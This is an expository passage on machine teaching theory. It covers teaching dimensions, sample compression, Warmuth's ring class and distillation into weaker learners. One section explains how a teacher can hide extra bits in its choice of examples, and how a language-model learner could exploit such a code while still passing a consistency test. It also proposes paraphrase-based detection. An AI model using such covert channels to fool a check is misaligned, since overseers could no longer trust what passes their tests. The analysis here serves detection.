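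The teacher and learner must also share a preference order. Specifying an arbitrary order over 1,001 concepts takes about 8,500 bits, whereas naming one concept takes ten. Agreeing on an order is therefore worthwhile only if it follows a short rule, such as "assume nothing is faulty unless shown otherwise", or if they use it for many lessons. Recursive teaching doesn't require them to communicate an order, because both can work out the layers themselves, provided they start from the same class of concepts and have enough computing power.

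Zilles and colleagues note that a human teacher may be unable to agree with a machine on an order because the two may represent a concept differently. The same difficulty would arise if AlphaGo taught a Go player, as they have no common list of concepts to rank or number. They could still share a general habit, such as preferring the most specific rule that fits, but this helps only if the teacher is right about which habits the learner has.

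### Two networks and their private code

Milli and colleagues studied this problem experimentally with two neural networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher received a concept and produced examples, and the student had to guess the concept from them. When the researchers trained both networks together to reduce the student's errors, the student learned to guess well, but from examples that made no sense to people. For a rectangle, the teacher gave two points with no obvious relation to its shape. In its summary of the work, OpenAI explained that networks trained this way might convey "dog" through images of llamas and motorcycles.

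One solution was to train the student and teacher networks one after the other. The student first learned from random true examples, such as ten points inside each rectangle, so it came to treat points as evidence of where the rectangle was. With the student fixed, the teacher then learned to teach it with two examples. It learned to give points near opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do.

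Another task used pictures that varied in size, colour, shape and border. To teach "red", the teacher showed a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. In 87 per cent of its lessons, the two pictures had only the required properties in common. This was true of 36 per cent of random pairs and none of the pairs from joint training. Keeping the student fixed was essential. When both networks were trained together, starting with the same pre-trained student, the examples were no easier to interpret than with joint training from the start.

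The researchers also tested the teacher's examples on people. In the picture task, 80 people saw two examples of each concept, then classified four new pictures, two of which belonged to the concept. The group with the teacher's examples got 76 per cent right, and the group with random examples got 71 per cent. In a harder task, 60 people had to learn which two line lengths were typical of a concept, and a concept counted as learned only if all five test ratings were right. They learned 18 per cent of the concepts from the teacher's examples and 8 per cent from random ones.

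The gains were statistically significant, but people learned less well than the student network. Many seemed to expect one typical length instead of two, so they accepted lines halfway between the examples. In the picture task, they paid too much attention to colour. The teacher had adapted to the student network, whose expectations people did not share. The researchers did not test people on the examples from joint training, so the results show that people learned better from the teacher's examples than from random ones, but not whether they learned better than they would have from a private code.

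### When an example is a long text or an image

Goldman and Mathias's test checks only whether the learner keeps the right concept when it receives more labelled items. It does not guarantee that the lesson conveys only the concept. A long text or an image contains far more information than its label. If any of 1,000 photographs would teach the same concept equally well, the teacher can send about ten extra bits on any subject by choosing among them. The learner can read this message and still keep the right concept when somebody adds more labelled photographs, so the scheme passes the test.

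The test can miss a code if the tester adds new examples only at the end. The definition concerns unordered sets, but a language model reads its examples in sequence. It could find the name of the concept encoded in the first document, adopt that concept and ignore everything after it, so examples added at the end would not change its answer. To detect this, a tester would have to insert new examples at the beginning and shuffle the rest. Even then, a finite number of trials could not establish that the model passes, because the definition covers every concept in the class and every set of true examples that could be added to that concept's lesson.

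A tester would probably learn more by replacing examples than by adding them. The tester could paraphrase the texts, or swap the photographs for others that show the same features, and check whether the learner still arrives at the same concept. If it does not, it was probably relying on something other than the intended evidence. If it does, the teacher is less likely to have hidden a code in the exact wording or pixels, but could still have hidden one in whatever the replacements preserved.

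## Teachability compared with learnability

So far, finding the number of examples a teacher needs has required a separate count for each class. For learning from random examples, the VC dimension gives a general rule. If it is *d*, a learner needs on the order of *d*/ε examples to reach error ε, regardless of the number of items or concepts. If a similar rule held for teaching, any class that was easy to learn would also be easy to teach.

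No such rule holds for the teaching dimension (TD). The class of machine parts has a TD of 1,000 but a VC dimension of only 1, because no concept labels two parts as faulty. Conversely, Goldman and Kearns proved that a class with a TD of 1 can have any VC dimension. For example, a class can have one concept for each of the 1,024 labellings of ten items, plus an extra item for each concept that is labelled 1 in that concept and 0 in all the others. The original ten items give the class a VC dimension of 10, but the teacher can identify any concept by showing only its extra item.

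The recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is a better candidate for a general rule, as it is only 1 for the machine parts. In *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015) interpret comparing RTD with VC dimension as asking whether exact teaching is much harder than approximate learning. Exact teaching can be much harder for infinite classes, because cut-offs on a continuous line have a VC dimension of 1 but no finite teaching sets. For finite classes, mathematicians have narrowed down the answer but not settled it.

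### Halving the class

Every finite class of *N* concepts contains at least one that can be taught with at most log₂ *N* examples. When the concepts disagree on an item, giving it whichever label fits fewer of them leaves at least one concept and at most half of them. Repeating this with the remaining concepts eventually leaves only one. After *k* examples, at most *N*/2ᵏ concepts remain, and at least one always does, so *k* cannot exceed log₂ *N*. The examples fit the last concept and no other, so they are a teaching set for it.

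The teacher cannot choose which concept this is. For the machine parts, the label that fits fewer concepts is "faulty", so the argument stops after one example at a concept that was already easy to teach. But recursive teaching needs only one easy concept at a time. After removing it, the teacher can apply the same argument to the remaining *N* − 1 concepts, and so on until the class is empty. This proves the limit from Doliwa and colleagues in the previous section, that the RTD is never more than log₂ *N*.

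The weakness of this limit is that it grows with the domain. According to the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, a class with VC dimension *d* on *n* items has at most

the sum, for *i* from 0 to *d*, of (*n* choose *i*)

concepts. For a VC dimension of 10 and 1,000 items, that is about 2⁷⁸, so the halving argument limits the RTD to 77. With a million items, the limit rises to 177. A learner with random examples would need no more of them in the larger domain than in the smaller one.

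### Limits from the VC dimension alone

Kuhlmann settled the simplest case in 1999 by proving that a finite class with a VC dimension of 1 has an RTD of 1. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2016) recount the proof in *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes*. Of all the labelled examples that fit at least one concept, choose one that fits the fewest. Suppose it fits more than one concept. Two of those concepts disagree on some other item, so both labels of that item occur together with the chosen example. Because the VC dimension is 1, the two items cannot show all four combinations of labels, so the concepts that do not fit the chosen example must all give the other item the same label, say 0. But then the other item with label 1 fits only some of the concepts that the chosen example fits, which contradicts the choice of an example that fits the fewest. The chosen example must therefore fit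 exactly one concept, and the teacher can remove that concept and repeat the process with the rest.

Later proofs extend this idea to higher VC dimensions. Moran and colleagues proved a limit on the order of *d* × 2ᵈ × log log *N*. In the example with a VC dimension of 10, log₂ log₂ *N* rises only from 6.3 to 7.5 when the domain grows from 1,000 items to a million. But the other factors are so large that the limit comes to several hundred thousand examples, compared with 77 from the halving argument.

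Chen and colleagues removed the dependence on *N*. Their teacher chooses a batch of 2ᵈ(*d* − 1) + 1 examples, rather than a single example, that fits as few concepts as possible, but at least one. They proved that these concepts have a VC dimension of at most *d* − 1. The teacher then chooses a smaller batch for those concepts, and continues until the VC dimension is 1, when one more example is enough by Kuhlmann's proof. For a VC dimension of 2, this takes a batch of five and then one more, so the RTD is at most 6. In general, the RTD is at most 2ᵈ⁺¹(*d* − 2) + *d* + 4, or 16,398 for a VC dimension of 10.

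*Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) lowered the limit to 39.3752*d*² − 3.6330*d*, or 3,901 for a VC dimension of 10. The limit from Chen and colleagues is still lower for VC dimensions up to 7. The 2017 proof counts how many different labellings the class can produce on any *x* items. Once *x* reaches about 4.7*d*, this number is at most about 1.72ˣ, well below the 2ˣ possible labellings. The proof then reduces *x* by one at a time. Each step adds a number of teaching examples roughly proportional to *x*, so the total is proportional to *d*². A limit proportional to *d* needs each step to add only a fixed number of examples, which Hu and colleagues regard as the bottleneck of their approach.

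Simon and Zilles asked in 2015 whether such a linear limit exists. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) still treats it as a conjecture and supports it with a family of ways to cut a network in two, for which the RTD is at most 2*d* + 2.

### Warmuth's class

The RTD can be higher than the VC dimension, though the known examples exceed it only slightly. The smallest is a class of ten concepts discovered by Manfred Warmuth. Picture five lamps in a ring. In every concept, two neighbouring lamps are lit, and the lamp opposite them is either on or off. With 1 for a lit lamp, the concepts are

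11000, 01100, 00110, 00011, 10001,
11010, 01101, 10110, 01011, 10101.

Any two lamps show all four combinations of lit and off. Both are lit in two concepts, both are off in two, and each is lit without the other in three. The VC dimension is therefore at least 2. It is exactly 2 because no set of three lamps shows all eight combinations. Three lamps in a row are never all lit, and lamps 1, 2 and 4 are never all off. Every other set of three is a rotation of one of these.

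The same counts show why the class is hard to teach. At least two concepts fit any two lamps the teacher shows, so no concept has a teaching set of two examples, and recursive teaching must begin with at least three. Three examples are enough for every concept. If lamps 1 and 2 are off and lamp 3 is lit, only 00110 fits. If lamp 2 is lit and lamps 1 and 3 are off, only 01011 fits. Rotating these two teaching sets gives one for each of the other eight concepts, so the RTD is 3.

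Chen and colleagues looked for wider gaps with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. The search was feasible only for classes that, like Warmuth's, contain every rotation of each of their concepts. It found a class of 100 concepts on 12 items with a VC dimension of 3 and an RTD of 5. Placing *k* copies of this class side by side gives a VC dimension of 3*k* and an RTD of 5*k*. The ratio of 5/3 was still the highest known when Hu and colleagues published their limit. They also found that classes whose RTD exceeds their VC dimension are rare, since a large class drawn at random almost certainly has an RTD below its VC dimension.

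For a VC dimension of 99, the highest possible RTD is therefore between 165 and 385,556. At a minute per example, a student would need less than three hours to study 165 examples and about 6,400 hours to study 385,556. These theorems give no figure for the concept behind move 37, because nobody knows the VC dimension of the class of rules that Go players treat as possible.

### No-clash teaching and the VC dimension

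No-clash teaching needs only two examples for Warmuth's class. If the lamp opposite the two lit neighbours is off, the teacher shows the two neighbours. If it is on, the teacher shows the opposite lamp and the first of the two neighbours clockwise. The lesson for 11010 is that lamps 1 and 4 are lit, which also fits 10110. But the lesson for 10110 is that lamps 1 and 3 are lit, which does not fit 11010, so the two concepts do not clash. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* proved that one example is not enough, so the no-clash teaching dimension (NCTD) equals the VC dimension here.

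Nobody has found a class whose NCTD is higher than its VC dimension. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* checked the classes in the literature whose RTD is higher than their VC dimension, and found none whose NCTD is too. In a finite class the NCTD never exceeds the RTD, so the quadratic limit also applies to the NCTD, but no better general limit is known. In October 2026, *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* still described it as an open question whether the NCTD can exceed the VC dimension. It confirmed that the NCTD does not in one family of classes, where the items are the points of a network drawn without crossing lines and each concept consists of a point and its direct neighbours. Two examples are always enough to teach a concept in these classes.

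Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, offered a proof that the inequality holds for every finite class, but the proof has a gap. The procedure is to find *d* examples that fit exactly one remaining concept, where *d* is the VC dimension, use them as the lesson for that concept, remove the concept and repeat. According to their Lemma 2, such examples exist in every round. But in Warmuth's class *d* is 2, and any two examples fit at least two concepts, so the procedure cannot start. If the lemma were true, the procedure would also be a form of recursive teaching, and no class could have an RTD above its VC dimension, but Kuhlmann found such a class in 1999. The inequality may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

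### Teaching from a fixed sample

In all of these schemes, the teacher can use any item in the domain. The theory of *sample compression* covers a teacher who has only a fixed collection of labelled examples, such as positions from past Go games. The teacher, called the compressor, receives a labelled sample that fits some concept in the class. The compressor sends a few of the examples and may add a few bits of extra information. The learner, called the reconstructor, receives only this message and must produce a rule that labels the entire sample correctly. The two can agree on a method in advance. The size of the message may depend on the class but not on the size of the sample.

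One example is enough for the cut-offs. The compressor keeps the lowest item with label 1, and the reconstructor places the cut-off there. If no item in the sample has label 1, the compressor keeps nothing, and the reconstructor places the cut-off past the end of the row. Four examples are enough for rectangles: the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of the points with label 1. The reconstructor draws the smallest rectangle around them. In both cases the reconstructed rule may be wrong about items outside the sample, which makes compression less demanding than exact teaching.

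Littlestone and Warmuth introduced compression in 1986 as a way to explain why some learning programs do well on new cases. If a few examples determine the rule, the rest of a random sample acts as a test of it. Suppose the sample has *m* random examples and the compressor keeps at most *k*, with no extra bits. Littlestone and Warmuth proved that the probability of an error above ε is less than

the sum, for *j* from 0 to *k*, of (*m* choose *j*) × (1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ʲ.

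For the cut-offs, *k* is 1, so after 1,000 draws the chance of an error above 1 per cent is less than 4.4 per cent. The direct calculation for the same learner gave a chance of about 5 per cent after 300 draws. The general formula gives a looser bound, but it applies to any class that has a compression scheme.

Every class with such a scheme is therefore learnable from random examples. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether the converse is true, and in 1995 Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a number of examples proportional to *d* is always enough. Some classes need at least *d* examples. In 2016 Moran and Yehudayoff published the first scheme whose size depends only on *d*, but that size is exponential in *d*. In October 2026, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* still listed this exponential gap as open.

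A month later, *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proved that O(*d*² log² *d*) examples and O(*d* log² *d*) extra bits are enough, where O means "at most a constant times". Cogentic, an AI system that coordinates several agents and was running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof on its own. The researchers asked it to resolve the conjecture and gave it no hints. Its first scheme needed on the order of *d*¹⁶ examples, and it improved this to *d*⁶, then *d*³, and finally to the published result, for a total cost of about $344. The researchers then simplified the proof.

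The theorem does not lower the upper bounds on RTD or NCTD. If the sample covers the whole domain, the compressor becomes an ordinary teacher who may also send the learner extra bits in a private code. Those bits are not evidence about the concept, and the lessons for two concepts may clash. For the RTD, Cai and colleagues still cite the quadratic upper bound from 2017. The theorem does show that a teacher who must choose from an existing sample can also succeed with close to *d*² examples, provided the learner only has to label that sample correctly.

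### How the proof works

The message specifies a shortlist of concepts and a weighted vote among them. The compressor and the reconstructor first put all the concepts in the class in any fixed order. The compressor then picks some items from the sample and ignores their labels. Concepts that label all the picked items the same way form a group, and the first concept in each group goes on the shortlist. On the row of 1,000 items, with the cut-offs in increasing order, picking item 617 puts the cut-offs up to 617 in one group and those from 618 onwards in another, so the shortlist consists of the cut-offs at 1 and 618. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, *m* items produce at most (*m* + 1)ᵈ groups.

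A further set of examples, this time with labels, determines the weights. The compressor starts by giving every shortlisted concept the same weight. In each round, it finds the item in the sample whose wrong label has the most total weight, adds that item to the message, and reduces the weight of the concepts that mislabelled it. After on the order of *d* log *d* rounds, a vote using the average weights from all the rounds labels every item in the sample correctly. The reconstructor repeats the calculation using the labelled items. The extra bits give their order and show which items also belong to the set that defines the shortlist.

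This works only if the concepts on the shortlist can be weighted so that, for every item in the sample, those giving the wrong label carry at most a quarter of the weight. The difficult part of the proof is finding a small set of items that produces such a shortlist.

The compressor begins with all the weight on one concept that fits the whole sample. If that concept comes first in the order, it is on the shortlist and the search is over. Otherwise, the compressor moves weight towards earlier concepts, but never lets more than 1/16 of the total support the wrong label for any item. It then adds items that split the groups further. Cai and colleagues proved that every round ends in one of two ways:

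- The shortlisted concepts hold at least a quarter of the weight. The compressor can then discard all the other concepts. This makes the wrong label's share at most four times as large, so it is at most a quarter, as required.
- The weight is spread over the groups more evenly than before, and its entropy, which measures this spread, has risen by at least a fixed amount.

The entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of groups, so it can rise in only about *d* log *d* rounds. Each of those rounds adds about *d* log *d* items, and the final round may add on the order of *d*² log² *d*, so the total is also on the order of *d*² log² *d*. Almost all of the message is therefore unlabelled items, which Cai and colleagues identify as the main obstacle to reaching the conjectured size.

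### Computing cost and rules outside the class

The theorem limits the size of the message but not the computation needed to write or read it. A reconstructor who followed the proof literally would have to search the whole class to find the first concept in each group, which is as impractical for large classes as it was for the greedy teacher. The constants in the proof are also so large that the limit for a VC dimension of 1 is more than two billion examples, although Kuhlmann's result shows that one example is enough to teach any concept in a finite class with that dimension. The theorem describes how the message grows with *d*, but it cannot be used to estimate the length of an actual lesson.

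It also applies only to concepts with two labels. Cai and colleagues cite Pabbaraju's result that, with infinitely many possible labels, some learnable classes have no compression scheme of bounded size.

The reconstructed rule also does not have to belong to the class. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one machine part is faulty, and the vote gives equal weight to "part 1 is faulty", "part 2 is faulty" and "part 3 is faulty". No part gets more than a third of the vote, so the vote labels every part as not faulty, which the learner had already ruled out. Chernikov (2026), in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proved that every class also has a scheme whose reconstructed rule always belongs to it, but its size is exponential in *d*. The near-quadratic result therefore requires a learner that can represent a weighted vote among many concepts, even if every concept in its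 class is simple.

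## When the weaker learner cannot represent the concept

No lesson can teach a learner a concept exactly if the concept lies outside the learner's class. The need to represent a weighted vote is one case of this limit, and the learner restricted to multiples of ten is another. The closest that learner can get to the cut-off at 618 is 620, which mislabels items 618 and 619.

The error of the best concept in the learner's own class is the *approximation floor*:

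floor = the minimum, over all concepts *h* in the learner's class, of the probability that *h* gives an item the wrong label.

No lesson can reduce the learner's error below its floor, because the learner always ends up with some concept in its class. The floor also depends on how often each item comes up. In this example, it is 0.2 per cent if all 1,000 items are equally common, but zero if items 618 and 619 never come up.

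### Exclusive-or

A lamp controlled by a switch at each end of a hallway is a small example of a high floor. The lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up, a rule known as exclusive-or. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. Suppose the learner can only use linear rules, which label the lamp as lit if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least *t*, where w₁ and w₂ are weights and *t* is a threshold.

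This learner cannot get all four cases right. When both switches are down, the sum is 0 and the lamp is off, so *t* must be above 0. When only one switch is up, the lamp is lit, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least *t*. But then the sum with both switches up is at least 2*t*, which is above *t*, so the learner wrongly labels the lamp as lit. It can get three cases right, for example with the rule x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, so the floor on its error rate is 25 per cent if the four cases are equally common. For each case, some linear rule gets only that case wrong, so in general the floor is the frequency of the rarest case.

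The teacher can remove this limit by first teaching a different concept, "both switches are up". That concept is within the learner's class, since x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 expresses it. Three examples are enough: label 1 for both switches up, and label 0 for each of the two cases with one switch up. The only other labelling consistent with these also gives label 1 to both switches down, and no linear rule can produce it. The new concept has the same value as the product x₁·x₂. If the learner can store that value and treat it as a third feature, then

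x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂

is exactly right in all four cases. It equals 0 with both switches down, 1 with either one up, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 with both up.

The extra feature increases the number of examples the learner needs. With three features, linear rules can produce all 16 labellings of the four cases, so the learner now needs to see all four to identify exclusive-or, and the whole course takes seven examples. The increase can be much larger if nobody tells the learner which product to add. With 100 yes-or-no features, linear rules have a VC dimension of 101. Adding one product raises it to 102, but adding all 4,950 products of two features raises it to 5,051, and the number of random examples the learner needs rises with it. A teacher who knows which intermediate concept matters can spare the learner most of those extra examples.

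Intermediate concepts can also form a chain. To tell whether an odd number of ten switches are up, a learner can take the exclusive-or of the first two, then the exclusive-or of that result and the third switch, and so on. It reaches the answer after nine steps, each of which combines only two values.

### Limits that intermediate concepts do not remove

Suppose instead that the learner can see only the first switch. Whichever way that switch points, the lamp is on for one position of the second switch and off for the other, so every rule gets exactly two of the four cases right. Whatever the learner computes from x₁, it cannot get its error below 50 per cent without access to the second switch.

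A learner that sees both switches but cannot store the product is in a similar position, because it has to start again from x₁ and x₂ each time. So a learner can overcome a limit if it can acquire the missing parts one at a time and keep them. The limit is permanent if the learner lacks the necessary inputs or cannot store the parts, but only for the learner as it stands, since a person who cannot keep ten intermediate results in mind can write them down.

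In Kim's example of *jeong*, the limit would be removable if a foreigner could first learn the relevant parts of Korean culture. The limit may or may not be removable for the concept behind move 37. Players might be able to build that concept from smaller ones, or it might depend on comparing more positions than a person can hold in mind, and no theorem shows which is true.

### How wide a network must be

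Researchers can study these limits experimentally through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, because they can choose the smaller model's size. An obvious measure of size is width, the number of values that a network's hidden layer can pass on at once. However, through what researchers call superposition, a layer of width 100 can represent many more than 100 features with little interference, if each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity and only a few features are active at any moment.

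Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, used superposition to derive a minimum width for the learner. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The teacher's features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive for a large fraction α of the time.
- The learner keeps the most important features and drops the others.
- The learner's hidden layer is the main bottleneck.

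Each dimension then has room for

g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) · ln(1/(1 − α)))

features. If every feature is active 1 per cent of the time, g is about 22, so a layer of width 100 can hold about 2,200 features. A learner of width *d* keeps *d* × g(α) features, and its loss is at least the total importance of those it drops, each weighted by its average squared activity. To keep all *F* features, it needs a width of at least *F*/g(α).

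The formula makes sense only for sparse features. If every feature were always active, the logarithm would be zero and the formula would give an infinite capacity, whereas Sarkar and Deka give the capacity in that case as one feature per dimension. They also do not prove the theorem for networks with many layers, so for language models it is a hypothesis to test.

The first test of the formula used small networks with one hidden layer, whose features were all known in advance. Across 48 configurations, the predicted and actual floors had a correlation of 0.93. It is less clear how close the predictions were in absolute terms. The abstract reports a median accuracy above 93 per cent, but the results section gives 93.9 per cent as the mean absolute percentage *error*, which would be very poor. The paper also describes the formula as predicting an upper bound on the floor, although the theorem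 states a lower bound.

The second test used Pythia-410M, a language model with about 410 million parameters. Sarkar and Deka trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into separate features, and counted 28,665 features in a middle layer. At the measured sparsity, the formula allows about 27 features per dimension, so the layer would need a width of at least 1,065 dimensions. Pythia's width is only 1,024, which leaves room for 27,568 features. Either the autoencoders found some features that are not there, or the formula is not a strict limit.

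They then distilled Pythia into five learners, each with 24 layers, the same as Pythia. The loss in the table measures how far each learner's predictions still differed from Pythia's after 30,000 training steps. It is given in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Learner's width | Features it should have to drop | Predicted floor, in units of importance | Remaining loss, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
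| 128 | 25,219 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The wider learners did better, as predicted. When Sarkar and Deka multiplied the predicted floor by 8.97 and added 0.623, the result accounted for 99.3 per cent of the variation in the loss. But they fitted two parameters to five points, and the fit fails completely without the added constant. They attribute the constant to the architecture, which is hard to accept for the widest learner, since it has the same width and depth as the teacher and could in principle copy it exactly. Its loss of 0.586 therefore probably comes from training, and part of the narrower learners' loss may too. Another 10,000 training steps did reduce the narrowest learner's loss by 2.8 per cent.

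A high loss also does not show which concepts are missing. Sarkar and Deka trained simple classifiers to detect six concepts from the networks' internal activity, including whether a text was in French, contained code or was about sports. The narrowest learner should have lost 88 per cent of the teacher's features, but the classifiers' accuracy changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average. For code, it rose from 84.0 to 86.9 per cent. Each of these very broad concepts probably draws on hundreds of features. Sarkar and Deka did not test whether individual fine-grained features disappear in the predicted order, which would be a much more direct test of the theorem.

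### What the data reveal

Having enough capacity does not help if the examples never bring out the concept. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, analysed this for linear classifiers that learn from the teacher's probabilities. Let w* be the teacher's weights and w₀ the learner's weights at the start. Training takes the learner to

w₀ + P(w* − w₀),

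where P keeps only part of the difference between the two. For a learner with full capacity, that is the part lying in directions in which the training examples vary. For a learner confined to a subspace of possible weights, P also removes whatever lies outside that subspace.

Suppose the teacher's weights for three features are 2, 3 and 4, and the learner's all start at 0. Each training example involves only the first feature or only the second. A learner that can use all three features ends up with 2, 3 and 0, because no example involves the third. A learner that cannot use the second feature ends up with 2, 0 and 0. It could still learn the third weight from examples that involve the third feature, but since it cannot use the second feature, more examples would not help it learn the second weight.

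The formula is less reliable when features occur together. Suppose the only training example has a value of 1 for each of the first two features, and the teacher's score is 5. A learner that can use only the first feature will match that score by setting its first weight to 5 instead of 2. It then agrees with the teacher on the training example but gives the first feature too much weight on other inputs.

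### When the teacher's extra features do harm

Teaching a learner a feature it cannot represent can do more damage than this. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) studied image classifiers trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes made to an image so that a classifier gets it wrong. They asked why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust learner.

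Small networks repeatedly fail on the same images. Lee and Chung used six methods to train 60 models of each architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. All 60 copies of the small network MobileNet-V2 misclassified the same 8,979 training images under attack, compared with 1,559 for the largest network. Most of the 8,979 images are therefore beyond what the smaller network can learn to classify robustly, rather than mislabelled or impossible to classify.

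Lee and Chung then proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that the choice of teacher can determine whether the learner withstands attack. Most training examples contain a feature *u* that the learner can represent, and a few contain a feature *v* that it cannot. One teacher uses only *u* and gives even odds on the examples with *v*. The other uses both features and is confident about all the examples. The learner acquires *u* from either teacher. But the confident teacher also trains it to give definite answers on the examples with *v*, where it can use only random noise peculiar to each example. It memorizes some of that noise, which an attacker can exploit on new images, even those with *u*. The learner's error under attack approaches zero with the uncertain teacher, but at least one half with the confident one, which is no better than guessing.

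Experiments on real images are consistent with this. Lee and Chung compared a confident and an uncertain teacher using five distillation methods. On ordinary images, the learners averaged 84.3 per cent accuracy with the confident teacher and 85.1 per cent with the uncertain one. Under a strong attack, they averaged 40.7 and 50.6 per cent. The two teachers also differed in other ways, but in another experiment Lee and Chung replaced up to 20 per cent of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robustness fell with the confident teacher and stayed stable with the uncertain one. So a teacher should sometimes provide less information than it has, though nobody has shown that this also applies outside adversarial training.

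### When distillation helps a weaker learner

Missing features can also be a reason to learn from a teacher instead of the original data. Suppose the true value to predict is 3*a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* vary independently around zero, and the learner can use only *a*. Its best rule is 3*a*. When it learns from the original data, the 2*b* in each label acts as noise, and with few examples this makes its estimate of the coefficient 3 inaccurate.

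A teacher that can use both features does not have this problem, so it learns the rule more accurately from the same data. It can then label as many new examples as the learner needs. Those labels still contain 2*b*, but its effect averages out over enough examples, and the learner gets close to 3*a*. The teacher brings the learner closer to its floor but does not lower the floor, because the learner will always miss the contribution of *b*.

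Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, proved a general version of this for linear regression. They compared a learner trained directly on *N* labelled examples with one trained on unlimited examples labelled by a teacher that had itself learned from *N*. If the learner's features cover only part of the teacher's, the distilled learner has a smaller expected error above its floor. For targets that depend heavily on weak features, the advantage grows with *N*, roughly in proportion to *N* to the power

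κ = (α_T − 1 − β)(1/α_T − 1/α_S).

Here α_T and α_S describe how quickly the strength of successive features falls off in the teacher and the learner. A larger β means that more of the target lies in the weak features. If α_T is 2, α_S is 4 and β is 0, κ is 1/4, and increasing *N* from 10,000 to 160,000 doubles the advantage, apart from logarithmic factors.

The comparison favours distillation because the distilled learner gets far more labels. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, it got 500,000 labels from the teacher, while direct training used 2,000 original ones. Such a gap is realistic where unlabelled examples are easy to collect. The larger supply may also explain why the extra features did no harm here but did in Lee and Chung's case. Wu and colleagues' learner keeps getting new examples and sees each one once, so it gains little by memorizing noise, whereas Lee and Chung's learner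 goes over the same limited set of images many times.

### Why closer imitation may not help

Distillation rewards the learner for matching the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. Suppose the correct value is 10, the teacher gives 8, and the learner currently gives 9. Training will move the learner towards 8. If it gets there, its error relative to the teacher falls from 1 to 0, but its error relative to the truth rises from 1 to 2.

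The same happens on a larger scale if the teacher lacks a feature that the learner could have used. In the regression example, a teacher that can use only *a* will give labels of 3*a*, so a learner that could have learned 3*a* + 2*b* from real data will learn 3*a* instead. Wu and colleagues proved that this error remains even with infinite teacher-labeled data whenever the teacher cannot represent a relevant part of the target that the learner can.

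Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, examined the difference between the two errors in small nonlinear networks. If *t₀* is the true value, *t* the teacher's answer and *s* the learner's, then

true error − imitation error = teacher's error + average of (*t₀* − *t*)(*t* − *s*),

where each error is half the average squared difference. In the example above, the teacher's error is 2. The last term is 2 × (−1) = −2 at the start, so the two errors are equal. Once the learner copies the teacher perfectly, the last term is zero and the learner's true error equals the teacher's.

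In Hara and Hino's model, the truth depends on a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent. They proved that making this factor stronger raises only the true error. The course of training and the imitation error stay exactly the same, because the factor never appears in the teacher's answers. Someone who watches only the imitation error would therefore miss the increase.

A learner with too little capacity imitates its teacher poorly. In Hara and Hino's calculations with a 12-unit teacher, a one-unit learner had an imitation error of about 0.34, compared with about 0.09 for large learners. A high imitation error after long training suggests a problem with the learner or its training. If the imitation error is low but results on the task are poor, that points to the teacher. Telling the two cases apart requires some correct answers from a source other than the teacher.

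### Small models and long solutions

In language models, these problems are hard to separate. The best-known evidence on small learners comes from *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025). They trained ten models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on worked solutions to mathematics problems from a set of 7,500. One comparison was between long solutions, with reflection and changes of direction, and short ones from a different teacher. Both teachers had 32 billion parameters. The other comparison was between solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters and solutions from one with 3 billion. The table shows the difference in average score on five mathematics tests, in percentage points. A minus sign means that the long solutions or the larger teacher gave worse results.

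| Learner (billions of parameters) | Long solutions compared with short | Larger teacher compared with smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (32) | +13.7 | +6.5 |
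| Llama 3.3 (70) | +3.8 | +4.3 |

All five learners with up to 3 billion parameters did worse with long solutions, and three of the five did worse with the larger teacher. Some of the differences are tiny. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the average by 0.67 points. For learners with 7 billion parameters or more, the smaller teacher was also smaller than the learner, so it is unsurprising that the larger teacher worked better.

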